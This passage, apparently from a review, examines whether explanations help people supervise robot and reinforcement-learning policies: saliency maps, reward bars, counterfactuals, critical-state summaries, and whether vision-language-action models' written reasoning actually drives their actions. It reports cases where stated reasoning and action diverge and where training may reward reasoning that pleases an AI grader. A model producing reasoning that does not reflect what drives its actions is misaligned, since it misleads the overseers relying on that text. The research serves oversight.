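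Each step discards something a supervisor might need. Without the signs, a supervisor who sees a chair outlined can't tell whether the robot will slow down or speed up as it gets closer to the chair. The map leaves out the turning rate, so an obstacle that makes the robot swerve may have no outline. It also leaves out the goal's position, which can affect speed.

The rescaling also discards the overall size of the values. Values of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, but so do values of 0.02, 0.01 and 0. An object can therefore get the thickest outline when hardly anything is affecting the robot's speed. Anderson and colleagues avoided this by dividing by the largest value they had found in 16,855 episodes of the game, so a moment when little mattered produced a faint map.

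Twenty-four people took part in the virtual reality study, none of them chosen for expertise in the robot's task. They watched the robot drive for three seconds, then ranked five objects by their importance to it. Each person did this with and without the outlines, and with and without a display of the laser beams. The researchers scored each ranking by Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / number of pairs

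The outlines raised the average from 0.42 to 0.52. Five objects make ten pairs, so if we ignore ties, the number of pairs people ordered correctly rose from about 7.1 to about 7.6.

This is a small gain for a test in which the display contained the answers. The order scored as correct came from the same values that set the thickness of the outlines, so the task partly measured whether people could read the display. People could also get most pairs right without the display, perhaps by assuming that objects near or in front of the robot mattered most.

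The laser beams did not significantly improve the rankings. When shown alone, though, they raised people's ratings of their own ability to perceive, understand and predict the robot from 4.6 to 5.5 out of 7, as much as the outlines did. Neither display significantly affected answers to a question about trust. Nobody had to predict the robot's next movement, so the study measured only opinion and one narrow kind of understanding.

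Tests with games give little more reason for confidence in saliency maps. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports that people could match maps to the Pacman scenes they came from, but that doesn't require knowing what Pacman will do next. In the later Ms. Pacman comparison by Towers and colleagues, people shown heat maps identified the agent's goal no better than chance.

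### Splitting the expected reward into parts

The invented robot vacuum near the stairs expected 4.5 points from the short route and 8 from the detour. These totals show which route it prefers but not why. Reward decomposition splits the value of each action into one part for each type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here c stands for a type of reward, such as picking up dirt. A display can show each part as a bar. For the vacuum, the bars would have these values:

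| | Dirt | Falling | Extra time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | +9.5 | −5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Detour | +10 | 0 | −2 | 8 |

The owner can now see that the detour is the better choice unless the penalty for its extra time is more than 5.5 points. On the next landing that penalty is 6 points, so the owner can predict that the robot will go along the edge.

To produce these bars, engineers must define the reward types before training and have the network learn a forecast for each. The method does not work for policies that only imitate demonstrations, including many vision-language-action models, because they have no rewards to split. The bars also do not show how the network arrived at its forecasts, which may be wrong.

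The agent in Anderson and colleagues' game made some wrong forecasts. It almost never attacked its own side, but its reward bars often showed large expected losses from harming friends, even for attacks on enemies. During training, the agent had sometimes made random moves, including attacks on friends, and the learning method had included the resulting losses in its estimates. The estimates stayed the same after training, when the random moves stopped. Only eight of the 124 participants pointed this out. All eight had seen the reward bars, and watching the agent play would hardly have revealed the problem.

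The participants were university students who had never taken an AI course. Most had played similar games. Some saw saliency maps, some saw reward bars, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. At 14 points in the game, the agent had to attack one of four objects. Participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did along with any explanation their group received. Their predictions therefore show whether explanations of earlier decisions help people predict later ones, which a supervisor needs to do. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions.

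People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). Neither type of explanation alone led to a significant improvement over the control group, although the two groups with reward bars did better than the two without them (p = 0.012). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

The explanations did not consistently help people predict the agent's decisions, and accuracy did not improve over the session. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and the control group predicted best. At one of these, some people in the control group had correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. People with both explanations tried to combine everything they had seen, and they ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined.

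A participant could earn marks for describing the agent by writing that it maximises its score, which the reward bars make fairly obvious. But to predict its next choice, she had to estimate the bars for four new options in her head. Some people can do similar reasoning. Narayan taught people the policies of simulated robots by demonstration and found that participants who worked backwards from a robot's behaviour to its rewards predicted the robot best. This may, however, be because better reasoners chose that approach.

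The study had a learned policy but no robot or domain experts, and it measured understanding rather than reliance.

### Changing the situation until the action changes

A counterfactual explanation shows a similar situation in which the policy would have acted differently, as in "it would have turned left if the corridor had been clear". It can help determine whether a self-driving car stops for the pedestrian or for the painted stripes, which saliency maps leave open. If the car drives on when the pedestrian is removed and the stripes remain, the stripes alone are not enough to stop it.

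A designer who edits scenes by hand tests only the changes she thinks of. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) automated the editing for agents in arcade games. They sorted recorded screens by the action the agent chose, then trained a network to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another. During training, a second network checked whether the new screen looked real and whether it belonged in the target group. The first network also had to turn the new screen back into the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes.

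The second network only approximates the agent, so an edited screen can produce the intended output from that network without changing what the agent would do. When the researchers gave edited screens to the agents, between 46% and 70% led to the intended action, depending on the agent. With an earlier method, between 17% and 28% did. For the remaining screens, a caption such as "here the agent would go right" would be false.

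Nevertheless, the edited screens helped people understand the agents. Online participants saw five moments of play from each of three Pacman agents and had to say which objects mattered most to each agent's strategy. They scored an average of 0.8 out of 3 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the earlier method's counterfactuals, and 1.65 with the new ones. An edited screen that fails to change the agent's action may still help with this task if the right object changes in it, but it would be less useful to a supervisor who took the caption literally.

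Part of the gain may come from how the researchers selected participants. They recruited 30 people per group and excluded some for carelessness, leaving 23 in the group given the new counterfactuals and all 30 in the group given none. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals, which could only apply to people who were given them. The study may therefore have compared the more attentive members of one group with everyone in the other.

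Participants also had to choose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. The counterfactuals made no significant difference in this task. Huber and colleagues suggest that people also needed to know more about the game. An aggressive agent can earn many points by eating ghosts, but many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

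Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, objected that two situations can look alike even though the agent could never get from one to the other. Their method searches through sequences of actions from the current situation. It favours short sequences that the policy is likely to follow and that reliably end in a situation where the policy takes the other action. In a simple grid game where an agent must shoot a dragon, all the counterfactuals it found led to the intended action, compared with 58% of those from Huber and colleagues' method. But it found no counterfactual in about a quarter of cases, often because a well-trained agent would never take the action in question.

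Participants saw two agents' decisions with explanations, then predicted what the agents would do in new situations without explanations. The 63 who had seen the new method's counterfactuals were right 76% of the time, and the 58 who had seen those from Huber and colleagues' method were right 71% of the time. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either method was better than giving no explanation.

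Participants had to say which of two agents would finish at low cost and which would finish quickly. The group with the new method chose correctly 53% of the time and the other group 59%. The difference was not significant, and guessing would have been right half the time. The choice did not seem to require much expertise, since one agent walked around walls to save costs and the other chopped through them to save time.

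Both counterfactual studies used learned policies, but neither involved a physical robot or domain experts. Choosing an agent is closer to relying on it than answering a quiz is, but participants did not have to supervise the agent they chose.

### From prediction to takeover

None of these experiments recorded takeovers, so they can't show directly whether explanations improve reliance. Higher prediction scores don't necessarily mean that explanations would improve it. As with takeovers, overall accuracy is misleading when failures are rare, because a supervisor who always expects the robot to do the right thing will score well but foresee none of its failures. A prediction test has to report accuracy separately for the robot's mistakes to be informative about reliance.

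Anderson and colleagues' results suggest that such a breakdown could be discouraging. When the agent's choice went against people's intuitions, none of the four groups predicted it better than chance. For four other decisions, at least three quarters of the control group, who saw no explanation, predicted correctly. A surprising action isn't always a mistake, but a supervisor most needs an explanation when her intuition would lead her to the wrong prediction.

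She also has to judge whether the action she foresees is a good one, which may be why participants who understood the Pacman agents better were no better at choosing between them. A domain expert should be better at making this judgment. For example, a surgeon who can foresee where a robot will place the next stitch can decide whether it belongs there. Better prediction might therefore help experts more than it helped the participants in these studies, but this is a conjecture because none of the studies recruited experts in the task.

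Good predictions can also make a supervisor less careful. A nurse who finds that the delivery cart's tree predicts its behavior correctly 19 times out of 20 has good reason to believe the tree when it wrongly predicts that the cart will brake for someone half hidden in a doorway.

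## Does a robot's written reasoning show why it acted?

The delivery cart's decision tree misled the nurse because it was a separate model that only resembled the policy. Some vision-language-action models themselves write a few sentences about the scene and what they are going to do before they move. Researchers call this text an embodied chain of thought. If the cart wrote "person ahead, so brake" and then braked, the nurse would naturally take the sentence as the reason, even though the network might have braked because of something in the camera image without using the sentence.

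### How one network writes and then moves

DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion parameters described in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026), is a good example because its written reasoning is easy to read and replace. The model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "turn on the stove", and generates its reasoning piece by piece, using each piece as input for the next. It then uses the images, the instruction and the finished text to produce ten time steps of movement. After the robot makes these movements, the model receives new images and generates a new text.

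We can write the process as a product of two probabilities, where "scene" means the images and the instruction:

P(text, action | scene) = P(text | scene) × P(action | text, scene)

The last term also includes the scene, so the action can depend on the images directly. The formula would still hold if the network produced the same action regardless of the text it had written.

Training doesn't prevent this. In the recipe that Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, use, the network receives one penalty when its text differs from the text in the training data, and another when its movements differ from the demonstrator's. Training minimises a weighted sum:

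total penalty = 0.5 × text penalty + 0.5 × action penalty

Suppose that in every demonstration with a person ahead, the text mentions braking and the cart brakes. The network can reduce both penalties by learning to describe people and, separately, to brake for them. Neither penalty rises if the braking doesn't depend on the description. The description and the braking will agree in familiar situations, where both skills work, but may disagree in unfamiliar ones.

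The training text isn't the demonstrator's own reasoning either. Wu and colleagues had Gemini, Google's AI model, write the plans from videos of the demonstrations, then checked the plans by hand. A network trained this way learns to write what a good observer would write about the behaviour.

It is also hard to tell from the outside which inputs a network uses. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested the model π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal, one of four groups of simulated tabletop tasks in the LIBERO benchmark. The model succeeded in 96.0% of trials normally and 96.5% when its movement-producing stage could not read the instruction. Success fell to 4.0% when that stage could not read the images, and to 11.5% when the images and the instruction could not mix at an earlier stage. The instruction had therefore probably affected how the network represented the images before the movement-producing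 stage used them. A second model, OpenVLA, failed every trial when its movement-producing stage could not read the text. These tests concerned instructions rather than written reasoning, but reasoning could affect movement just as indirectly.

### Useful, consistent or faithful

People may call a robot's reasoning "good" for any of three reasons. It may improve performance, as when carts that write before moving have fewer accidents than carts that don't. It may match the action, as when a cart writes that it will brake and then brakes. Or it may be faithful, meaning that the cart brakes because of what it wrote.

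In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning. They argue that faithful reasoning must agree with the robot's action, but that agreement alone doesn't show the reasoning is faithful. Text can improve performance without being faithful. For instance, learning to describe people might help a network detect them, even if the description plays no part in the robot's decision to brake.

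Foutter and colleagues tested whether performance was linked to reasoning quality in Alpamayo, a family of driving models that write a short justification before they output a path. On 200 recorded scenes, they compared a version trained only on annotated demonstrations with one trained further by reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' justifications differed in substance and whether each matched the scene. The further training often brought the predicted path closer to the human driver's even when the justification had not changed or had become worse. If the justification guided the path, one would expect better paths to come with better justifications more consistently.

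### Checking each step of the reasoning

A model can write that it will brake, and brake, after describing a pedestrian who isn't there. Foutter and colleagues therefore check more than the last step. Their own driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification, and a manoeuvre such as "yield" or "turn right", and then outputs a path. They ask five yes-or-no questions:

- Does the description match the images?
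- Does the justification follow from the description?
- Does the manoeuvre follow from the justification?
- Does the path carry out the manoeuvre?
- Does the path also fit the justification?

The reasoning counts as consistent only if the answer to all five questions is yes. Training required asking these questions millions of times, so the researchers had Gemini label a set of examples and trained a smaller network, Pinocchio, to reproduce the labels. On 100 examples that four people had also judged, Gemini agreed with the majority 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the question. Pinocchio matched Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy of 87%. The driving model earned reward for staying close to the human driver's path and for responses that Pinocchio accepted.

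The table shows results for models trained on American roads and tested on about 20,000 recorded scenes from Germany. Path errors are relative to those of the model rewarded only for its path.

| Training after demonstrations | All five checks passed | Path fits justification | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 43.2% | +47% |
| Reward for the path | 43.4% | 59.1% | – |
| Reward for reasoning like the expert's | 57.5% | 64.8% | +3% |
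| Reward for the path and Pinocchio's score | 61.4% | 71.1% | +4% |

Training with Pinocchio made the reasoning considerably more consistent but slightly reduced accuracy, and nearly four in ten responses still failed at least one check. The size of the gain is uncertain because Gemini both supplied Pinocchio's training labels and scored the final results, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce reasoning that Gemini scores well.

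Foutter and colleagues also used Gemini to add hazards, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. They counted how often a model recognised the hazard, changed its path appropriately, and linked the two. Their model did all three in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%. This difference, about five scenes against three, could easily be chance, though they describe it as a 1.6-fold improvement. In one scene, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield to the cyclist but then steered without slowing down.

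Even a model that passed every check might not be faithful. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that it could compute its path without using the text and still write a perfectly consistent account. To rule this out, researchers have to change the text and see whether the path changes.

### Changing the text to see whether the action follows

An intervention test changes the robot's written reasoning and keeps the images and instruction the same. Suppose the cart sees a person and writes "person ahead, so brake", and the researcher replaces this with "corridor clear, so continue". If the cart now continues, the text affects its action. If it still brakes, it is probably responding to the person in the image.

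Editing a robot's written reasoning can show that the reasoning guides its actions only if the action changes to match the new text. A network may behave differently after any unusual input, so researchers also try nonsense, or no text at all. If nonsense changes the movements as much as a meaningful edit does, the meaning probably isn't causing the change.

The strict definition that Foutter and colleagues use requires that the scene affect the robot's action only through the text. If a researcher changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever it sees. Probably no useful robot could satisfy this completely, because a few sentences can't contain the exact position of everything it must avoid. A nurse wouldn't want it to either, because in the example above, only the cart that ignores the false sentence avoids hitting someone.

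Trinh and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks by changing the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning, or both. They ran 600 trials per condition.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names the wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong objects | The model's own, based on that instruction | 11.5% |
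| Names the wrong objects | What the model writes when the instruction is correct | 59.3% |

The main result is in the last two rows, where the robot received the same wrong instruction both times but correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points. Success rose on all ten tasks. If the text had only repeated what the model took from the images, replacing it would have made no difference.

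The recovery was partial and varied greatly by task. Success at turning on the stove rose from 3.3% to 90.0%, but success at putting a wine bottle on a rack rose only from 0% to 10.0%. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it remained 38.0 points below normal. The comparison also combines the effects of removing misleading text and supplying correct text. A trial with the wrong instruction and no reasoning would have separated them.

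When a policy follows its text, errors in the text can make it fail. In the second row, wrong object names in the reasoning lowered success by 20.8 points even though the instruction was correct. Trinh and colleagues examined recordings of five such trials. In the two failures, the text named cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went to it. In the three successes, the text named something that wasn't in the scene, and the robot did the correct task anyway. Five trials are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the model is more likely to follow its text when the text names an object in the scene.

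### Why correcting the same model can change almost nothing

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, also worked on DeepThinkVLA and found that better reasoning text did not improve its performance. They trained a second network to read the reasoning as the model wrote it and estimate whether it would be correct. When the estimate was low, the second network steered the model towards wording with a higher estimate. An AI judge compared the texts with the images. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct choices of what to do next rose from 68.8% to 85.9%.

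Yet the robot succeeded in 78.3% of 1,509 simulated trials with the corrections and 78.9% without them. The corrections turned 68 failures into successes, but they also turned 77 successes into failures.

Karnik and colleagues also tested replacing the reasoning altogether, using 100 trials. The success rate was 86% with the model's own text, 89% with correct text, 91% with the intended action reversed, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. None of the differences was statistically significant, although effects of up to about ten points remain possible. Reversing the intended action changed the gripper's commands in 18.8% of the edited cases, compared with 22.2% for gibberish.

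The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Trinh and colleagues gave the robot a wrong instruction, so only the corrected reasoning contained the real goal. In Karnik and colleagues' study, the instruction was correct and already gave the robot its goal, so the reasoning could add only details.

The tasks also differed. All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so the robot can't tell from the images which one the user wants. In another LIBERO group, eight of the nine scenes have only one task each, so the robot can largely work out the goal from the images. In an earlier round of tests by Trinh and colleagues, wrong object names in the reasoning lowered performance by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three groups. Only about a quarter of Karnik and colleagues' 1,509 trials came from LIBERO-Goal.

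The two teams also corrected different kinds of error. A wrong object name can send the arm to the wrong side of the table, whereas a wrong statement about what the gripper is holding contradicts the images that the network also receives. DeepThinkVLA already named objects correctly 94.4% of the time in Karnik and colleagues' data, so correcting object names, which helped most in the other study, could not help much in theirs.

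The stage of the task probably matters too. The choice of object affects the whole approach, while a statement about the grip matters mainly when the fingers should close or open. In one case, the model wrote that it was grasping the cream cheese when it was still approaching it. Correcting this hardly changed its next ten steps, perhaps because the robot had to keep approaching anyway.

Karnik and colleagues also tried wrong object names with a correct instruction, and the robot succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 86% with the original text. The confidence interval for this change runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7. The average loss in Trinh and colleagues' earlier tests was larger, at about 8 points over the four groups, which is outside that interval. The two teams edited the text in different ways, which may explain the difference, but neither study tested this.

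### Other models respond differently

Corrections worked better on Alpamayo 1.5, which Karnik and colleagues tested in a driving simulator with the same steering method. In one example, the model was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow but wrote that it should proceed because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers substituted text that identified the arrow, the car slowed to a stop. In the 300 clips where the uncorrected model strayed furthest from the recorded path, corrections reduced the share with a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 clips, collisions did not fall significantly.

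The car also seemed to act on the statements about braking in the corrected text. The number of these statements rose 2.2-fold on the difficult clips, and the total slowing that followed them rose 2.9-fold.

Written reasoning may affect movement most when the images leave a choice open, though this is a conjecture. In the turn-arrow example, both lights were visible and the text determined which one applied. In LIBERO-Goal, the text determined which of several visible objects to use. But even a model that responds to its text on average can fail to follow it when an expert would most like to rely on it, as when Alpamayo failed to slow for the cyclist.

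Trinh and colleagues also report contrasting earlier results, in which the written reasoning strongly influenced what the robot did. When another team gave the model GraspVLA reasoning for one task and an instruction for a different one, it carried out the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never the one in the instruction. In the study that introduced embodied chain of thought, rewriting a robot's text according to human feedback raised its success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. An expert may therefore be able to correct some robots by editing their text, but success with one model or one kind of mistake is weak evidence that editing will work for another.

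### Checking the plan before the robot moves

Designers can make the robot reject actions that don't match its text, rather than ask whether the text caused the action. Wu and colleagues built such a check for a model that writes a plan like "pick up the soup" before each part of a task. On familiar tasks, the plans were essentially always right, and most failures came from the movements. For example, the robot might write that it will pick up the soup and then pick up the cream cheese.

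The system proposes ten different sequences of movements for the current plan and simulates the outcome of each. GPT-4o, an AI model from OpenAI, checks whether the predicted final image fulfils the plan. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

With the check, the robot succeeded in 94% to 97% of familiar simulated tasks. When the researchers changed the background and the camera's viewpoint, it succeeded in 45%, more than 17 percentage points better than the next-best method. The check can't produce a sequence that fulfils the plan if none of the ten would. GPT-4o can also misjudge fine contact between the gripper and an object. The simulator could predict outcomes almost perfectly because the robot was acting in that same simulator. A physical robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings.

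The check makes the text a better forecast of what the robot will do. It also gives the text influence over the robot, since a different plan would lead the system to choose different movements. But it doesn't show why the network proposed those movements. It also compares the outcome with the robot's plan rather than with what the user needs, so if a surgical robot planned to cut the wrong vessel, a perfect check would help it do so.

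### Finding which parts of the image matter

Researchers can also directly test how images affect a robot's actions. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make saliency maps by running the policy 100 times with random parts of the image blurred. They score each region by how much the action tended to change when that region was blurred.

The researchers then calculate what share of the most influential regions falls on things that should be irrelevant, such as shadows or the wall. A robot might write "stack the cups on the red cup" while a shadow affects its movements more than the cup does. A reader could see this in the heat map but not in the text.

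Zhang and colleagues tested π0.5 on 41 simulated tasks, five times each. The more the policy relied on irrelevant regions, the less often it succeeded, with a correlation of −0.77. But the tasks included both familiar and unfamiliar ones, and unfamiliarity might cause both the failures and the reliance on irrelevant regions, so the correlation doesn't show that this reliance caused the failures.

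Each map takes 5.18 seconds to produce, while the policy chooses an action in 0.079 seconds, so the method is useful for inspecting a robot before or after its work but not for supervising it live. Someone also has to mark which regions are irrelevant, and an expert could help. A surgeon, for example, knows that glare on a metal tray should not affect where the needle goes.

### What an expert can infer from the text

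To predict the robot's next move, a supervisor needs text that agrees with the action, even if the text isn't faithful. She also needs to know how often that kind of statement agrees. In Karnik and colleagues' uncorrected trials, DeepThinkVLA's statements that it would grasp or release something were a poor guide to what it did. In the ten steps after such a statement, the fingers moved accordingly 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise barely moved. Some of the inaction is harmless, since the robot may have to reach a bowl before grasping it. But after the model wrote that it would release an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

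A mistake in the text is not a good reason to take over either. The AI judge found at least one error in 42.8% of DeepThinkVLA's texts, though the rate is probably lower in ordinary use, because the researchers selected scenes in which the model had contradicted itself. But even if only one text in ten contained an error, independently of the others, a task that required ten texts would have at least one error about 65% of the time. A supervisor who stepped in at every error would interrupt most of these tasks, including many that would have ended well.

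The text also can't replace a counterfactual test of whether a car stops for the pedestrian or for the painted stripes, because a well-trained network would output "stopping for the pedestrian" in either case. Before an expert tries to correct a robot by editing its text, someone should test that kind of edit on that model.

None of these studies measured how a robot's written reasoning affects experts' reliance on the robot. They all tested learned policies in simulation or on recorded driving, and nobody had to decide whether to take over. Foutter and colleagues' annotators judged the quality of the text, which is closer to an opinion than to reliance. An experiment on reliance would need to include cases where the text is right but the action is wrong, because a supervisor who believes the text would let the robot fail. It would also need cases where the text is wrong but the action is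 right, because a supervisor who believes the text would interrupt a robot that was acting correctly.

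## Can people learn when to take over by watching selected behaviour?

A supervisor who can't rely on a robot's written explanations can still watch its behaviour, but most of that behaviour is uninformative. On an empty highway, a good driving policy and a bad one both keep going straight, so an hour of watching may not show which is better. Designers therefore try to show people the few moments that reveal the most about a policy.

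### Finding the moments that matter

Huang and colleagues look for critical states, where the choice of action matters most, and define them in two ways. One definition uses entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible actions:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

If five actions are equally likely, the entropy is 2.32 bits. If one has a probability of 0.96 and the other four have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.32 bits. A state counts as critical when the entropy is below a threshold that the designer chooses.

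The other definition uses the value of each action, or the total reward the robot can expect from it:

gap = value of the best action − average value of all actions

Suppose a car has five possible manoeuvres when the vehicle ahead brakes hard, with values of 10, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The average is 3, so the gap between the best value and the average is 7. This gap is the value the car would expect to lose by choosing a manoeuvre at random instead of the best one. On an empty road the values might be 10, 9, 9, 9 and 8, which average 9 and give a gap of 1. With a threshold of 5, only the braking case counts as a critical state.

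The entropy definition only works if the policy acts randomly when the choice hardly matters. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reward this randomness, so a policy can always choose an action worth 10 over one worth 9, which makes every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. Even then, they found the value gap more reliable, because a policy can get the bonus without behaving randomly. For example, if the wheels have a maximum turning angle, the policy can spread its probability over many steering commands beyond that limit, which all have the same effect.

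Neither definition suits a policy that only imitates demonstrations. Such a policy usually has no action values, and its entropy may be low simply because the demonstrators all did the same thing. If they all picked up a cup with the left gripper, the policy will strongly favour it even if the right gripper would do just as well.

To choose what to display, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 time steps of driving and kept the 10% with the largest gaps. Many of these 1,000 states were nearly identical, so an algorithm grouped them into ten clusters by how the policy's neural network represented them. People then saw what the policy did in the most critical state from each cluster.

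Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, argues that critical states summarise a policy concisely because the policy has no strong preference among actions anywhere else. A supervisor who has seen these states should be able to decide whether to take over in any new situation. She can leave the robot alone if she thinks the choice of action doesn't matter, or if she has seen the robot handle something similar. She should take over if she thinks the choice matters and the display included nothing similar.

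Other formulas select different moments. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that makes short video summaries, uses the gap between the values of the best and worst actions. Suppose the five values are 10, 9, 9, 9 and 0, so one action is disastrous and the rest are fine. The gap between best and worst is 10, compared with 9 for the braking vehicle, but the gap between best and average is only 2.6, compared with 7. HIGHLIGHTS would therefore rank this situation first, while Huang and colleagues' formula would rank the braking vehicle first because only one of its actions is good.

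HIGHLIGHTS also shows what happens around each moment. The version in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) includes the ten states before the chosen one and the ten after it. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an earlier study in which people watched such clips of three Pacman agents with different amounts of training. The clips helped them judge which agents were better. That is useful for choosing a robot, but a supervisor also has to know when the chosen robot will fail.

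### What people did after seeing critical states

Huang and colleagues tested this with two experiments. The first used Pong, a video game in which two players bat a ball back and forth. The researchers assembled the critical states by hand to control their flaws. One set was correct. The others each contained one flaw: a critical state was missing, an unimportant state appeared as critical (mildly or clearly so), or the paddle moved the wrong way. A final group saw no critical states and learned only that the policy "wins in 95% of cases". The 72 online participants, about 12 per group, then looked at six still images and said whether they would take over in each.

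People who saw the wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help than people who saw the correct set (p < 0.0001 for each). They also chose to take over more often in two of the six images. A missing or superfluous critical state hardly affected the ratings. Both seemed to make people somewhat more willing to take over, but this could have been chance (p = 0.11).

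This pattern makes sense, because anyone can see a paddle move the wrong way, but noticing a missing state requires thinking of something that isn't on the screen. Yet the method depends most on people noticing missing states, because these show that the robot has failed to learn something. With about 12 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

After seeing the correct set, almost half the participants still said they would take over in the images where the ball was about to reach the paddle, although the set had shown the policy handling similar moments. People lose nothing by saying "yes" to a still image, so they might intervene less in a real game. Inexperience may also have contributed. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices intervened early, while intermediate and expert operators waited until the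 robot met an obstacle.

The second experiment used two learned policies that steered a simulated car past slower traffic. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed about once per 700 time steps. The other had trained for 3,000 rounds and crashed about once per 640. The rates were similar partly because the car could steer but not brake, which made many crashes unavoidable. But the less trained policy also failed in a few simple situations that the other handled.

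Sixty online participants each learned about both policies from critical states, from random states, or from a one-minute video. They then looked at nine still images, seven of which showed critical situations, and rated how likely they would be to take over in each. Only the group that saw critical states was significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). This group was also less inclined than the other two to take over from either policy. Seeing critical states therefore seems to have made people more willing to let the car drive and better at telling the two policies apart.

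Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but the evidence that the display affected them was weak (p = 0.1). Trust ratings alone would have given little reason to prefer critical states to a video.

This study is better evidence about reliance than any of the explanation quizzes, because it compared a better and a worse policy under several displays and asked about takeovers. But participants only said what they would do, without controlling a car. The main result also combines all seven critical images, so it can't show whether people knew where the worse policy fails or just had a lower opinion of it.

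### What ten pictures can leave out

The method relies on the viewer to know the task, notice what is missing, and generalise correctly from ten examples to everything else, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge is a heavy burden. Although the method is meant for experts, they recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, without selecting for expertise. Many of them could presumably drive, so the second experiment may come close to testing experts. It is much weaker evidence about whether a surgeon could spot a missing critical state in ten images of suturing.

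Expertise might help people notice gaps in what they are shown, but it can't establish why a gap is there. Suppose a driver sees that none of the ten images shows a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The policy may not treat that situation as critical. Or the policy may treat it as critical, but the clustering grouped the image with one of a pedestrian on a crosswalk and displayed only the crosswalk image. Or perhaps nobody crossed away from a crosswalk during the recording. A situation that arises on average once in 50,000 time steps has only about an 18% chance of appearing in a recording of 10,000 steps.

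The driver could find out by asking to see clips with such a pedestrian. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a tool that lets people query an agent's behaviour and returns video clips. Such a tool would suit experts, who know which situations to ask about.

The values that determine which states are critical may also be wrong, because they come from the same training as the policy. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) checked how well an agent's network indicates which moments matter. They returned to a moment in a game, made the agent act at random for n consecutive steps, and then let it continue normally. They repeated this many times to estimate how much reward the agent lost on average by acting randomly. When n is 1, this loss equals Huang and colleagues' value gap if the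 values are accurate and the policy chooses the best action.

The researchers compared these costs with a quick estimate, how much more strongly the agent's network favoured its top action than its bottom one, and found only a weak relationship. One Pong agent won by an average of more than 20 points out of a possible 21, yet its network appeared to underestimate the importance of some situations. A policy can therefore perform almost perfectly and still produce a misleading set of critical states.

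Some failures also have no single critical moment. In Beamrider, a shooting game, one random action usually did the agent little harm, but 16 in a row usually did serious harm. The *Royal Majesty* similarly went off course over many hours, and no single minute of steering would have seemed decisive. A display that scores each action separately would be unlikely to include any part of such failures.

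Grushin and colleagues estimate the agent's safety margin at each moment, meaning how many random actions in a row it can tolerate. In Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins accounted for 47% of the agent's losses. A summary of only those moments would be an efficient way to show many of the losses, but it would miss more than half of them.

Huang and colleagues leave open what to do about a policy that performs well but has strange critical states. They suspect that people shouldn't trust it, because it will probably fail in situations unlike those it was trained on. That caution seems reasonable for a car that brakes for empty crosswalks. But the Pong agent suggests that strange critical states can also come from poor value estimates in a policy that acts well.

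### Choosing examples to suit the learner

A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) argues that choosing behaviour by entropy or value gaps ignores what the viewer already believes. A driver learns little from seeing a car stop at a red light if she already expected it to. An alternative is to teach viewers by choosing examples that correct their mistakes.

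Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, taught people about simulated robots in this way. One robot delivers packages and loses 1 point for each action and 3 points for driving through mud. If it takes two extra actions to avoid the mud, a viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is at least 2 points. If it drives through the mud when avoiding it would take four extra actions, the viewer can infer that the penalty is at most 4 points. Someone who had only seen the robot vacuum take its detour had not seen this second kind of example.

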